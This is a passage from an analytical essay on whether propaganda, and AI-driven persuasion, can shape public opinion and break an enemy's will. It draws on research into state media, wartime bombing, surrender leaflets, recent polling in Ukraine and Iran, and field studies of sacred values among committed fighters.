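Governments can also prepare the public for a particular policy over many years. They can control television by owning stations or, as in Peru in the 1990s, by bribing the owners. La Lova (2025), in *Priming for War*, examined coverage of Ukraine on Russian domestic television from 2009 to 2019. RBC, a relatively independent channel, devoted a much larger share of its coverage to Ukraine after the state intervened in 2016. La Lova makes no claim about how the coverage affected viewers, which would be hard to separate from the effect of everything else they heard.

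Even a state with a near-monopoly on news has trouble persuading people when bad news persists. About 60 percent of Russians named television as their main source of information just before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and during its first year, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. Trust in television and viewership both fell markedly in 2024 and 2025. Re: Russia links the decline to the Kremlin's failure to show convincing military success, although the internet had already been drawing viewers away for a decade.

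A foreign occupier usually has less control than any of these governments. The United States stayed in Afghanistan for 20 years, long enough for children to start school and finish university. But Afghans could also listen to the Taliban, clergy and their own families.

### What AI could change

AI could make propaganda cheaper, but cost has not been much of an obstacle. In a 2017 paper, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media comments a year. The writers, largely government employees, mostly praised the country or changed the subject, and rarely argued with critics. AI could write more of these comments, or better ones. But if Huang is right that heavy propaganda impresses people partly because it takes effort, cheap propaganda would be a weaker sign of strength, because running a chatbot doesn't require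 a powerful state.

Responsiveness would be a larger change, because a chatbot can answer an objection at once and a television presenter can't. In the largest experiments, conversations changed opinions considerably more than written messages did. A teenager who doubted the textbook could question an AI tutor at any hour and get a patient reply every time. Over several years of school, this might strengthen the effects that Cantoni and colleagues found, but the chatbot experiments lasted minutes or weeks, so they don't measure effects over years.

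Tailoring propaganda to individuals is less certain to help. Russian state media already tell some people that Ukrainians are Nazis and others that the West has duped Ukrainians. In the experiments, personal details made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although a government might know far more about its citizens than the researchers knew about their participants.

A chatbot could also censor less visibly. In 2014, China blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users responded by acquiring software to evade the block, which also gave them access to other forbidden sites. People can see that a page is blocked, but they might not notice that a chatbot's fluent answer is incomplete. The students in Chen and Yang's study rarely looked for news they didn't know about.

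Current models already reflect some state control. Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), found that models from Chinese companies refused to answer questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models did, and tended to give shorter and less accurate replies when they did answer. A refusal is as obvious as a blocked page, so these models are not yet very good at subtler censorship. Hannah Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in the kind of data used to train models outside China, and showed that commercial models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Neither study measured whether the chatbots' answers changed users' minds.

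More persuasive AI would not lower the price of bread or undo deaths at the front. Propagandists could use a chatbot to blame someone else for these losses, which may work for a while if people can't see the cause for themselves. It would be harder to shift the blame for something people experience directly, such as a police officer demanding a bribe every week. Better writing also would not remove distrust of a known sender. Croats and many Ukrainians understood the broadcasts, and some became more hostile because of who was speaking.

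A ruler might get more from an AI that listened to people than from one that tried to persuade them. Fear stops people from telling dictators about corrupt officials and failing policies, and millions of private conversations with a chatbot could reveal these problems early enough to fix them. But the conversations could also reveal whom to arrest, and once people suspected that, they would have good reason to tell the chatbot that everything was fine.

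## Wartime evidence on breaking an enemy's will

A dictator can keep rival messages away from schoolchildren for years, but an army that wants its enemy to give up cannot, because the enemy government runs the schools and the press. The army can use bombs and blockades to make fighting on more painful, so most of the wartime evidence concerns coercion, or a mixture of coercion and communication, and bears on persuasion only indirectly.

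### Why stronger sides lose

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack argued that a weaker side can win because it has more at stake. The Algerian rebels were fighting for their country's existence, while France's own existence was not at risk. For a great power, such a war competes with other demands on the government's money and attention. If victory doesn't come quickly, politicians and voters begin to question whether the war is worth fighting, so the weaker side only has to avoid defeat until then.

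On Mack's account, a great power would gain most from persuading its own public. To persuade the enemy, it would have to convince them that their survival was not at stake, when it may be.

Stronger sides also win less often than they used to. They won 88 percent of their wars against much weaker opponents between 1800 and 1849, but only 49 percent between 1950 and 1999, according to Ivan Arreguín-Toft's figures in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013). He doubts that this is because the stronger side has less at stake, partly because leaders of strong countries often convince themselves that a small war is vital. American leaders, for example, feared that communism would spread from Vietnam to its neighbours.

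In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft argues that a war's outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. If both fight conventional battles, the side with more tanks and soldiers usually wins. If a conventional army chases guerrillas who avoid battle, the war drags on and the weaker side has the advantage. In his data, the stronger side won 76 percent of wars when the two sides used similar approaches and 37 percent when they used opposite ones. Against guerrillas, a "similar" approach can include attacking the civilians who support them. The British beat Boer guerrillas in South Africa partly by burning farms and interning families in camps, where more than 20,000 women and children died.

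Resolve still matters in this account, because a long war hurts the stronger side partly by exhausting its public's patience. An AI that persuaded voters to keep supporting the war would let the army fight for longer, but it would not help the army find the guerrillas.

Joshua Kertzer (2019) analysed great-power military interventions from 1946 to 2003 and concluded that resolve depends on both the situation and the character of the people in it. The situation includes what people would lose by fighting and what they would lose by backing down, such as their reputation. In his UC Santa Barbara abstract, he argued that people's patience, self-control, attitude to risk and concern for honour affect which of these losses they mind more. A leaflet about casualties would therefore be a poor way to persuade someone who mainly fears humiliation.

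A simple calculation shows which beliefs a persuader might try to change. Suppose people prefer to fight on as long as

w × V − C > T

w is their chance of winning, V is the value they place on victory, C is the further cost they expect from fighting, and T is the value of the terms they would get by stopping now. Losing after fighting on counts as zero. If victory is worth 100, the chance of winning is 50 percent and the cost is 20, they will stop only for terms worth at least 30. If bad news from the front cuts their chance to 30 percent, they will accept terms worth 10.

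Violence raises C, but it can also raise V by making people want revenge, or lower T by convincing them that an enemy who bombs their homes won't treat them decently afterwards. Fighters who treat a cause as sacred may refuse to make this calculation.

### Bombing and civilian morale

After the Second World War, the US government's Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed thousands of German and Japanese civilians about the effects of air raids. Bombing had made Germans more frightened, more tired and less confident of victory. But they kept working efficiently as long as they had the means to, and the heaviest bombing lowered morale little more than moderate bombing did. The researchers partly attributed this to the power of a police state. Germans who had given up hope of victory could do very little about it, so bombing reduced their support for the war but didn't stop them from going along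 with it.

In Japan, the survey estimated that 2 percent of people expected defeat in June 1944, compared with 46 percent a year later and 68 percent just before the surrender. More than half of those who expected defeat gave conventional air raids as the main reason. But they were recalling their opinions after the war, to interviewers working for the country that had bombed them. A small group of leaders, not the public, decided when to surrender, and historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs, the Soviet Union's entry into the war and the naval blockade each affected their decision.

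In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared more than thirty air campaigns and found that governments gave in when bombing threatened to defeat their military strategy, but rarely because it made civilians suffer. American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 failed because the guerrilla war in the south needed few supplies. Bombing in 1972 worked better because North Vietnam was mounting a conventional offensive that depended on fuel, roads and bridges.

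Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter found a similar pattern in a statistical study of air campaigns from 1917 to 1999. Attackers succeeded more often when the target's military was vulnerable, but the vulnerability of its civilians made no detectable difference. Attackers succeeded less often when they demanded that the target change its leaders.

These comparisons may understate the effect of threatening civilians, because an easily frightened government may give in before any bombs fall and so never appear in the data. Many campaigns also hit soldiers and civilians at once, so researchers must judge which attacks mattered.

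In a 2018 paper, Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin avoided some of these problems by using a natural experiment in South Vietnam. American officers rated each hamlet's security with a computer program that combined the answers to 169 questions. The program calculated a precise score but rounded it to a whole number before anyone saw it, so two nearly identical hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were rated 2 and 3. Planners bombed hamlets with lower ratings more heavily, so comparing hamlets just on either side of a rounding threshold shows the bombing's effect.

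Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced people's participation in non-communist civic groups. Dell and Querubin also compared villages on either side of a boundary between military regions. The US Army relied on overwhelming firepower on one side, while the Marines tried harder to win villagers over on the other. Insurgents probably attacked more often in the Army's region, and people there had worse opinions of the Americans and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is less reliable because the regions may have differed in other ways.

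None of these studies tested the effect of a message. They suggest that governments respond more to a lower chance of winning (w in the calculation above) than to greater harm to their civilians (C). A persuader could try to lower the enemy's estimate of w without bombing, but would need some other way to convince the enemy that it was losing.

### Why soldiers keep fighting

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had both worked in wartime intelligence, used interrogations and surveys of German prisoners to study why the German army kept fighting when it was clearly losing. In a 1948 article, they concluded that most soldiers fought for the small group of comrades who gave them protection, company and respect. Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology had little effect, partly because many soldiers hardly thought about politics. Until the last months of the war, most prisoners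 still said they trusted Hitler.

Deserters were often men who had never fitted into their units, including conscripts from countries that Germany had occupied. Appeals, especially practical ones, worked better once a unit had broken up or run out of supplies. The best-known Allied leaflet, a safe-conduct pass bearing General Eisenhower's signature, promised prisoners food, medical care and removal from the danger zone.

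The historian Omer Bartov objected that casualties on the Eastern Front destroyed these groups of comrades faster than new ones could form, yet the army fought on. He put more weight on Nazi indoctrination and on savage discipline, under which the German military executed around 15,000 of its own men. His emphasis on indoctrination fits the evidence that Nazi schooling left lasting beliefs. If he is right, propaganda can strengthen soldiers' will when their own government has years to influence them.

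Shils and Janowitz relied on prisoners from the Western Front, and men who surrendered may have differed from those who died fighting. But whichever explanation is right, enemy leaflets had little influence on soldiers, and an enemy chatbot on a soldier's phone would still have to compete with the influence of the men in his trench.

### Surrender appeals

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops. Some told a particular division that it would be bombed the next day. The bombers came as promised, which made the next leaflet easier to believe. The coalition took more than 80,000 Iraqis prisoner. American officers reported that 98 percent of the prisoners they questioned had seen a leaflet, 88 percent had believed it and 70 percent said it had influenced their decision to surrender.

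By then, many of these soldiers had endured more than five weeks of bombing and were short of food and water. The figures also have a selection problem. Suppose leaflets reach 98 percent of an army of 100,000, and 80,000 soldiers would surrender anyway because they are hungry and surrounded. Then 98 percent of the prisoners will have seen a leaflet, even if the leaflets influenced nobody. Measuring the leaflets' effect would require a control group of similar units that received none. Prisoners also have good reason to tell their captors that the leaflets were convincing.

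The longest-running American effort of this kind was Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms", which offered amnesty, money and job training to communists in South Vietnam who changed sides. It began in 1963 and recorded about 194,000 defectors. The yearly number rose from about 18,000 in 1968 to 47,000 in 1969, after the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, had suffered heavy losses in the Tet Offensive. Most defectors were low-ranking southerners, and in interviews they talked more about danger, hardship and missing their families than about politics. Few regular soldiers from North Vietnam defected. They were far from home, and the programme could not return them to their families.

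The total also overstates the programme's success. Some of these people were civilians who wanted the benefits, and for a time the programme paid rewards to anyone who brought in a defector, which encouraged fraud. A genuine defector might have been about to desert anyway, or might rejoin the guerrillas later. His departure also did not make the communists' army smaller if they could recruit a replacement.

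Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes (2020) dealt with much of the selection problem in their study of radio broadcasts that encouraged members of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to come home. Like Yanagizawa-Drott in Rwanda, they compared areas with better and worse radio reception. The broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths. This is some of the best evidence that words can weaken an armed group. But the group had kidnapped many of its fighters as children, and the broadcasts, which often featured former fighters and relatives, told them that they could return safely. Many listeners probably already wanted to leave and needed to know that they would survive.

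### Ukraine

Ukrainians' resolve has weakened since 2022, but much less than it would have if it had declined at a constant rate. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks whether Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace quickly and preserve its independence. Only 8 to 10 percent of respondents accepted this until May 2023, but 32 percent did a year later, according to Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions*. The share was 38 percent in mid-2025, according to Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*, and 33 percent that December, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*.

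Most of the change came in the year when Ukraine's counteroffensive failed and American aid stalled for months. Those events are a more likely cause than propaganda, because Russia had been urging Ukrainians to give up since the first day of the invasion.

In 2026, KIIS asked about a more specific deal, in which Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of the Donbas it still held in exchange for American and European security guarantees. In January, 52 percent rejected it, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026). By October, 61 percent did. Mukhina's *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (2026) reports that the share willing to endure the war for as long as necessary reached 62 percent the same month, while the United States was easing sanctions on Russia and Russia was bombarding Ukrainian cities.

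That increase did not last. In *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (2026), Anton Grushetskyi of KIIS reported that only 55 percent were willing to endure indefinitely by late November and early December. He suggested that Russian attacks on civilians and winter power cuts might have contributed to the fall. Most of the fall came from people becoming undecided rather than setting a limit on how long they would endure. Heavy attacks coincided with rising resolve in one survey and falling resolve in the next, so neither result can show how the attacks affected resolve.

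The same survey contained a small experiment. KIIS read each respondent one of three versions of the Donbas deal, chosen at random:

| Terms of the deal | Reject (percent) | Accept (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees, with no details | 61 | 33 |
| Ukraine withdraws first and gets limited American guarantees, without troops, air defence or free weapons | 75 | 19 |
| Western troops arrive first and must repel any new Russian attack | 51 | 42 |

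Each version went to only 320 to 355 people, so the individual figures could be off by about 7 points. The 24-point gap between the strong and weak guarantees is still too large to be due to chance. Better terms (a higher T) made many more people willing to stop fighting, although half still refused.

A persuader could try to exploit this by convincing Ukrainians that foreign troops would come and fight. Ukrainians have reason to doubt this, because Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when it gave up its nuclear weapons, and Russia invaded anyway.

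These polls leave out people living under Russian occupation or abroad. Some respondents may also be reluctant to tell a stranger on the phone that they would give up land. But half of the Ukrainians in a late November poll, reported in NV's *Half of Ukrainians would view peace deal with Russia as a compromise* (2026), said that peace mattered more than victory. Wanting peace evidently doesn't make people accept whatever terms they are offered.

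### Iran

In 2026 the United States and Israel tried to break the will of Iran's government, which many Iranians hated. Its security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. The American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. The most intense fighting stopped after 39 days, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. But the talks had stalled by early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes, and the Americans were blockading Iranian ports.

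The Iranian government's resolve survived the death of its leader. In Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026), Nima Mina notes that the main security institutions kept working, the leadership did not split decisively, and no nationwide uprising followed. Political Wire's *U.S. Faces an Iran More Willing to Withstand Pressure* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* describing the new government as closer to a military junta, dominated by the Revolutionary Guards and more willing to take risks. Arab News' *With war likely over, Iranian rulers must face demands* (2026) reports that hard-liners wanted to rearm and believed that Iran had won. This agrees with Horowitz and Reiter's finding that demands for new leaders make coercion harder. Rulers who expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, have little to gain from giving in.

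What happened to the Iranian public's resolve is much harder to establish. In *What We Don't Know About Iran and Why It Matters*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman warned after the fighting paused that there was still no systematic information on public opinion inside the country. Polls after Israel's shorter war with Iran in June 2025 had already disagreed. In a telephone poll by the University of Maryland, nine in ten Iranians said the Revolutionary Guards had succeeded in punishing Israel with missiles. GAMAAN's *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War* (2025), an online survey by a research foundation based in the Netherlands, found that 44 percent blamed their own government for starting the war and 33 percent blamed Israel. Iranians may be afraid to criticise the government on the phone, while GAMAAN found its respondents through software for evading censorship, whose users may be unusually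 hostile to the government.

GAMAAN surveyed 31,450 people inside Iran in June 2026, using the same kind of software. In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War*, Ammar Maleki reports that about 60 percent were pleased that the war had weakened the Islamic Republic, but 42 percent called the attack military aggression against Iran. About 38 percent said they had supported foreign military intervention both before and after the war, while 8 percent had turned against it and 4 percent had come to support it. The sample may lean against the government, but the war apparently changed few respondents' minds about foreign intervention.

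Some experts think the attacks made Iranians rally behind their country. Mina describes an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article in which Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argue this from conversations with Iranians, including critics of the government. They don't say how many people they spoke to or how they chose them. Mina also cites a 2024 study of 46 international conflicts in which support for governments fell on average. People being bombed may fail to revolt simply because they are looking for shelter and caring for their families.

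### The PRISONBREAK operation

During the 2025 war, a campaign on X used AI to urge Iranians to revolt. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a network of more than 50 fake accounts, which the researchers called PRISONBREAK. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, concluded that an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one was most likely responsible.

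On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison's entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real. About half an hour after the video appeared, the accounts began telling people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners.

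The crowds didn't come. Most of these posts attracted almost no real engagement, although one had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

The network had also urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight each evening, and posted videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so. At least some were manipulated or recycled from other accounts. The videos drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, but the operators shared posts in large online groups and may have paid to promote them. Nobody knows how many viewers were in Iran, where the government blocks X, or whether anyone shouted because of the videos.

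The balcony videos were an attempt to make the opposition look larger (to raise S, in Kuran's terms) to people who already disliked the government. This was a sensible aim, because many Iranians were willing to oppose the government in public under some conditions. About a quarter of GAMAAN's respondents said they had joined the protests of January 2026. Of those, 55 percent gave a call from Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, as one of their reasons, while only 10 percent mentioned Donald Trump's declaration of support. These reasons are self-reported, but they suggest that a known Iranian leader could mobilise far more people than a foreign president.

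The prison appeal is a poor test of what a much better AI could do. Anonymous accounts asked strangers to walk towards a building that had just been bombed, with armed guards nearby. A more persuasive post would not have made the walk safer. The video did fool news editors, but they risked only an embarrassing correction.

### When messages shorten wars

Messages have helped end fighting when they carried credible news that the war was lost, that surrender was safe or that the terms were acceptable. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped leaflets on Tokyo revealing the Japanese government's secret offer to surrender and the Allied reply. Marquis Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, read one and feared the leaflets would provoke a military revolt. He urged the emperor to settle the matter at once, and the emperor ordered the surrender that day. The leaflet worked because it was true and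 reached one of the few people who could act on it.

Most Japanese forces overseas then laid down their arms on the emperor's orders. But Hiroo Onoda, a lieutenant hiding in the Philippines, thought the leaflets announcing the end of the war were an enemy trick. He also rejected newspapers and messages from his family, and kept fighting until 1974, when his former commander flew out and relieved him of duty in person. Better-written messages would hardly have helped, because he had decided that any such message must be a forgery.

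An AI could try to exploit a commander's authority by imitating his face and voice. In March 2022, a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The government had warned people to expect such a video, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one denying it. A better forgery might work for a few hours on a unit that had lost contact with its headquarters. But each forgery soldiers discover gives them more reason to doubt a genuine order to surrender, as Onoda did.

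AI could be more useful to an army that can make enemy soldiers a genuine offer. Since 2022, Ukraine has run a hotline and a chatbot that help Russian soldiers arrange to surrender. A more capable system could tell each soldier which route to take, how to avoid being shot by either side and what would happen to him afterwards. That would make surrender safer and more attractive without changing his opinion of the war. If enough soldiers used it, their commanders might negotiate too, as many Afghan commanders did in 2021. But the system would depend on how the army treated its prisoners, because soldiers would stop using it if they heard that the army had shot earlier callers.

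## Field studies of sacred values and committed fighters

A safe way to surrender is most useful to soldiers who already want to stop, and less useful to people who regard their cause as sacred. A sacred value is a commitment that its holder refuses to trade for material benefits. Examples are a claim to holy land and, for some people, democracy. Showing people who hold such values that surrender would leave them better off may not persuade them at all.

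### Measuring devotion

Researchers usually identify sacred values by asking people whether they would give something up in exchange for a benefit to themselves or their community. A value counts as sacred if they refuse no matter how large the benefit. Some studies use real money. *What Sustains Wars*, by the anthropologist Scott Atran (2025), describes offering people cash to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it. Other studies also require that social pressure would not change the person's mind. Under that definition, any finding that sacred values resist social pressure is partly circular.

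Identity fusion is the feeling of being one with a group. To measure it, researchers ask people to choose among pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a large one for the group, with different amounts of overlap. Only those who choose complete overlap count as fused. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* found that going through painful experiences together produces fusion. Its samples included military veterans and football fans.

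Atran calls people who have both a sacred value and a fused identity "devoted actors", and expects them to make the greatest sacrifices. Researchers dispute how much each matters. In the six online surveys reported in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, fusion predicted support for fighting and dying better than sacred values did, though this may be because the questionnaire for fusion was better.

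Devoted actors are a minority in most of the populations Atran describes. They made up about a fifth of Gazans in a survey in January 2025, after 15 months of war, and about a third of residents in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment. A persuader who won over everyone else could still face an insurgency from this minority.

### Offers of money for sacred land

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond when offered something in exchange for compromising a sacred value. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some ruled them out no matter what was offered in return.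 These absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

Each person then reacted to hypothetical peace deals. A randomly chosen third heard only the basic deal, a third heard it with an added benefit, and the rest heard it with a symbolic concession by the other side. These are three of the six deals:

| Who heard it | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
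|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
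| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit made non-absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. In the earlier calculation about when people stop fighting, money should raise T, the value of the terms on offer. For absolutists it seems to have lowered T, presumably because they took the offer as an insult.

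The symbolic concessions made absolutists less hostile, although they brought no material benefit. Among settlers, a concession cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. For example, if 20 percent would have felt that way without the concession, about 6 percent would after hearing of it. Among refugees, a concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at a suicide attack. People did not seem to think the concessions made the deals more likely to work, so the concessions probably appealed to them because the other side was giving up something it also held sacred.

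Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check only for changes in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Most of their results would also have been significant under a stricter two-tailed test, except the fall in settlers' average support for violence after a concession.

Some leaders reacted in the same way. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, replied, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," when Atran raised the idea of American aid. He said an Israeli apology for Palestinian losses in 1948 would be important as a beginning, but he also wanted something done about the lost houses and land. He may have been bargaining.

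Material benefits can still win over a wider public. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* surveyed representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians on 256 possible deals. Both publics preferred 55 of them to the status quo, and the most popular deals offered practical gains such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases. These results are averages that include many people who are not absolutists.

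An AI could work out which concession would matter most to an enemy and how best to word it. But the refugees were imagining a concession by the Israeli government, which would lose political support at home for making it. A concession forged by a chatbot would lose its value as soon as Israel denied it.

### Fighters against Islamic State

Gómez and colleagues interviewed 56 fighters who had fought Islamic State for the Iraqi village of Kudilah. The interviews took place in early 2016 and were reported in *The devoted actor's will to fight* (2017). The fighters were 19 Peshmerga (soldiers of Iraq's Kurdish region), 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. In the battle, about 90 Islamic State fighters had faced several hundred opponents, and more than half of the 90 had died.

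The researchers asked which of five things each fighter would do for a sacred value: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. The Peshmerga accepted an average of 2.6 of these, the Kurds in the Iraqi army 1.8 and the militiamen 1.7. When they made fighters choose between their values and their groups, 59 percent put at least one value before their family. Those fighters were willing to make more sacrifices than the others. In an online study of 545 Spaniards, more than 77 percent of those facing a similar choice put their family first.

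Fighters also rated each side's physical strength and its "spiritual formidability", meaning the strength of its convictions, by enlarging or shrinking a picture of a body. They rated the United States as physically strong but spiritually weak, and Islamic State as the reverse. The more a fighter thought his own side surpassed Islamic State in conviction, the more sacrifices he was willing to make. Relative physical strength made no detectable difference. Together, though, the two ratings accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in willingness.

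Gómez and colleagues also ran 14 online studies with 6,649 people in Spain, asking about milder sacrifices such as losing a job or going to jail. Conviction again predicted willingness better than physical strength did. In two studies, people who saw Islamic State as spiritually strong were the least willing to make sacrifices for democracy. A propagandist could therefore try to convince enemies that the propagandist's side will never give up, instead of attacking their cause. However, Islamic State earned that reputation partly because its fighters did not retreat even from lost battles, and an AI could not easily create such a reputation with words.

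### What the neighbours think

In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) examined whether committed people weigh costs and benefits at all when a sacred value is at stake. They recruited 30 men from Barcelona's Pakistani community who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In a brain scanner, each man rated his willingness to fight and die for twelve values, six of which were sacred to him. One sacred value was that nobody should ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad.

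The men's ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for the others, and the men answered faster when the value was sacred. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and benefits, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were also less active for sacred values. Hamid and colleagues take this as a sign that the men were following a rule instead of calculating. But these areas have other functions, and they may have been less active because the men had settled the question years earlier and didn't need to work it out again.

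The researchers then showed each man invented figures, which they presented as the average ratings in Barcelona's Pakistani community. Some were 2 points lower than his own. When the men rated the values again straight after the scan, their willingness to fight and die had moved towards the false averages. This happened for both sacred and other values, even though the low figures for sacred values provoked more outrage.

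A made-up statistic, presented without an argument, changed what some very committed men said they would do. It doesn't seem to have changed their values. Six months later, the 18 men the researchers could still reach mostly regarded the same values as sacred.

Other people's behaviour can also harden commitments. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues studied Moroccan immigrants in Spain for *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (2018). Atran reports that when these men felt excluded, values that had only been important to them became sacred, and they became more willing to make sacrifices for those values. If an occupying army humiliates people at checkpoints, it may create sacred values faster than its chatbot can weaken them.

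### From answers to acts

None of these studies tested a skilled persuader. Ginges and colleagues proposed deals, Hamid and colleagues supplied a false average, and Gómez and colleagues mostly asked questions. Someone who refuses to sell a value may still listen to an argument about what that value requires. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* comes closer to testing arguments. It found that information about a concrete future threat to democracy could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes towards the conflict. But Atran describes far-right partisans in the United States and Europe who disregarded fact-checks of misinformation about their sacred values. Chatbots have talked many people out of conspiracy theories, but those experiments did not select people who held those beliefs sacred.

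Saying that one would die for a cause is also much easier than dying for it. The fighters at Kudilah had at least risked their lives, and those who had been wounded said they were more willing to make sacrifices. Most participants in the other studies had not taken such risks. In August 2005, Israel evacuated more than 8,000 settlers from Gaza. Many had vowed never to leave, but soldiers and police removed them in about a week, and few settlers used serious violence. They had rejected the government's money but then acquiesced to its force.

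Samples of active fighters also overstate how committed recruits are. Suppose 30 of 100 recruits hold the cause sacred and all of them stay, while 60 of the other 70 desert. A researcher who then visits the front will find that 30 of the remaining 40, or 75 percent, hold the cause sacred. Gómez and colleagues could not compare devoted fighters with uncommitted ones, because every fighter they interviewed at Kudilah was fused with a group and held a value sacred. Studies of peaceful causes have a similar problem. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* reports that more than 70 percent of participants recruited at demonstrations were fused with their group, compared with 41 percent in the study that introduced the measure.

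### How committed people stop fighting

Former extremists rarely abandon their beliefs, according to research that Hamid and colleagues cite. More often they disengage, meaning they lose the motivation to fight for those beliefs. Disengagement is enough if the goal is to stop the fighting, but a ruler who wants legitimacy needs people to change their minds.

Many fighters leave because they are exhausted or because their leaders decide for them. Weierstall, Bueno Castellanos and colleagues (2013), in *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, interviewed 252 former fighters in Colombia. Those who had left on their own, mostly guerrillas, were generally tired of fighting. Those who had left in groups, mostly paramilitaries, generally left because their leaders had reached an agreement with the government, whether or not the fighters themselves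 wanted to stop.

Appeals from relatives can also help, but only with some fighters. *Rebel radio* (American Economic Association, 2020) attributes 297 of the 2,073 recorded returns from the Lord's Resistance Army to radio appeals, or about one in seven. An aid worker quoted in Ross's *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?* said defections are rare when the group isn't under military threat.

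Leaders can change what a sacred cause demands. In 1997, imprisoned leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group declared a ceasefire. Some members ignored it and killed 62 people at Luxor four months later. The leaders later wrote books arguing that Islamic law forbade the violence they had once justified, and the government let them visit prisons to explain this to their followers. The group never resumed its campaign. But the group was already losing when its leaders changed course, and prisoners who accepted the new doctrine could hope for release.

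The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought Turkey for four decades, is a more recent example. Atran's team had found that only its members matched Islamic State's fighters in their willingness to make sacrifices. One of them told the researchers that he trusted the party's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, whom Turkey has imprisoned since 1999. In February 2025, Öcalan called on the party to disband, and in May it announced that it would. The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) reports that the group's leaders said the withdrawal from Turkey was complete by October 2026, but that nobody had independently verified how many fighters and weapons remained.

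Öcalan's words mattered, but so did years of military pressure and the prospect of a deal. Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026) describes a law that came out of direct negotiations with him. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye prepares next phase of PKK disarmament* reports that legal relief for members under that law depends on the state confirming that the group has surrendered all its weapons.

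A leader can also lose followers by compromising. An Islamic State fighter told Atran's team that he would stop trusting the holy warriors if they ever compromised on Islamic law.

### Defeat, time and Japan after 1945

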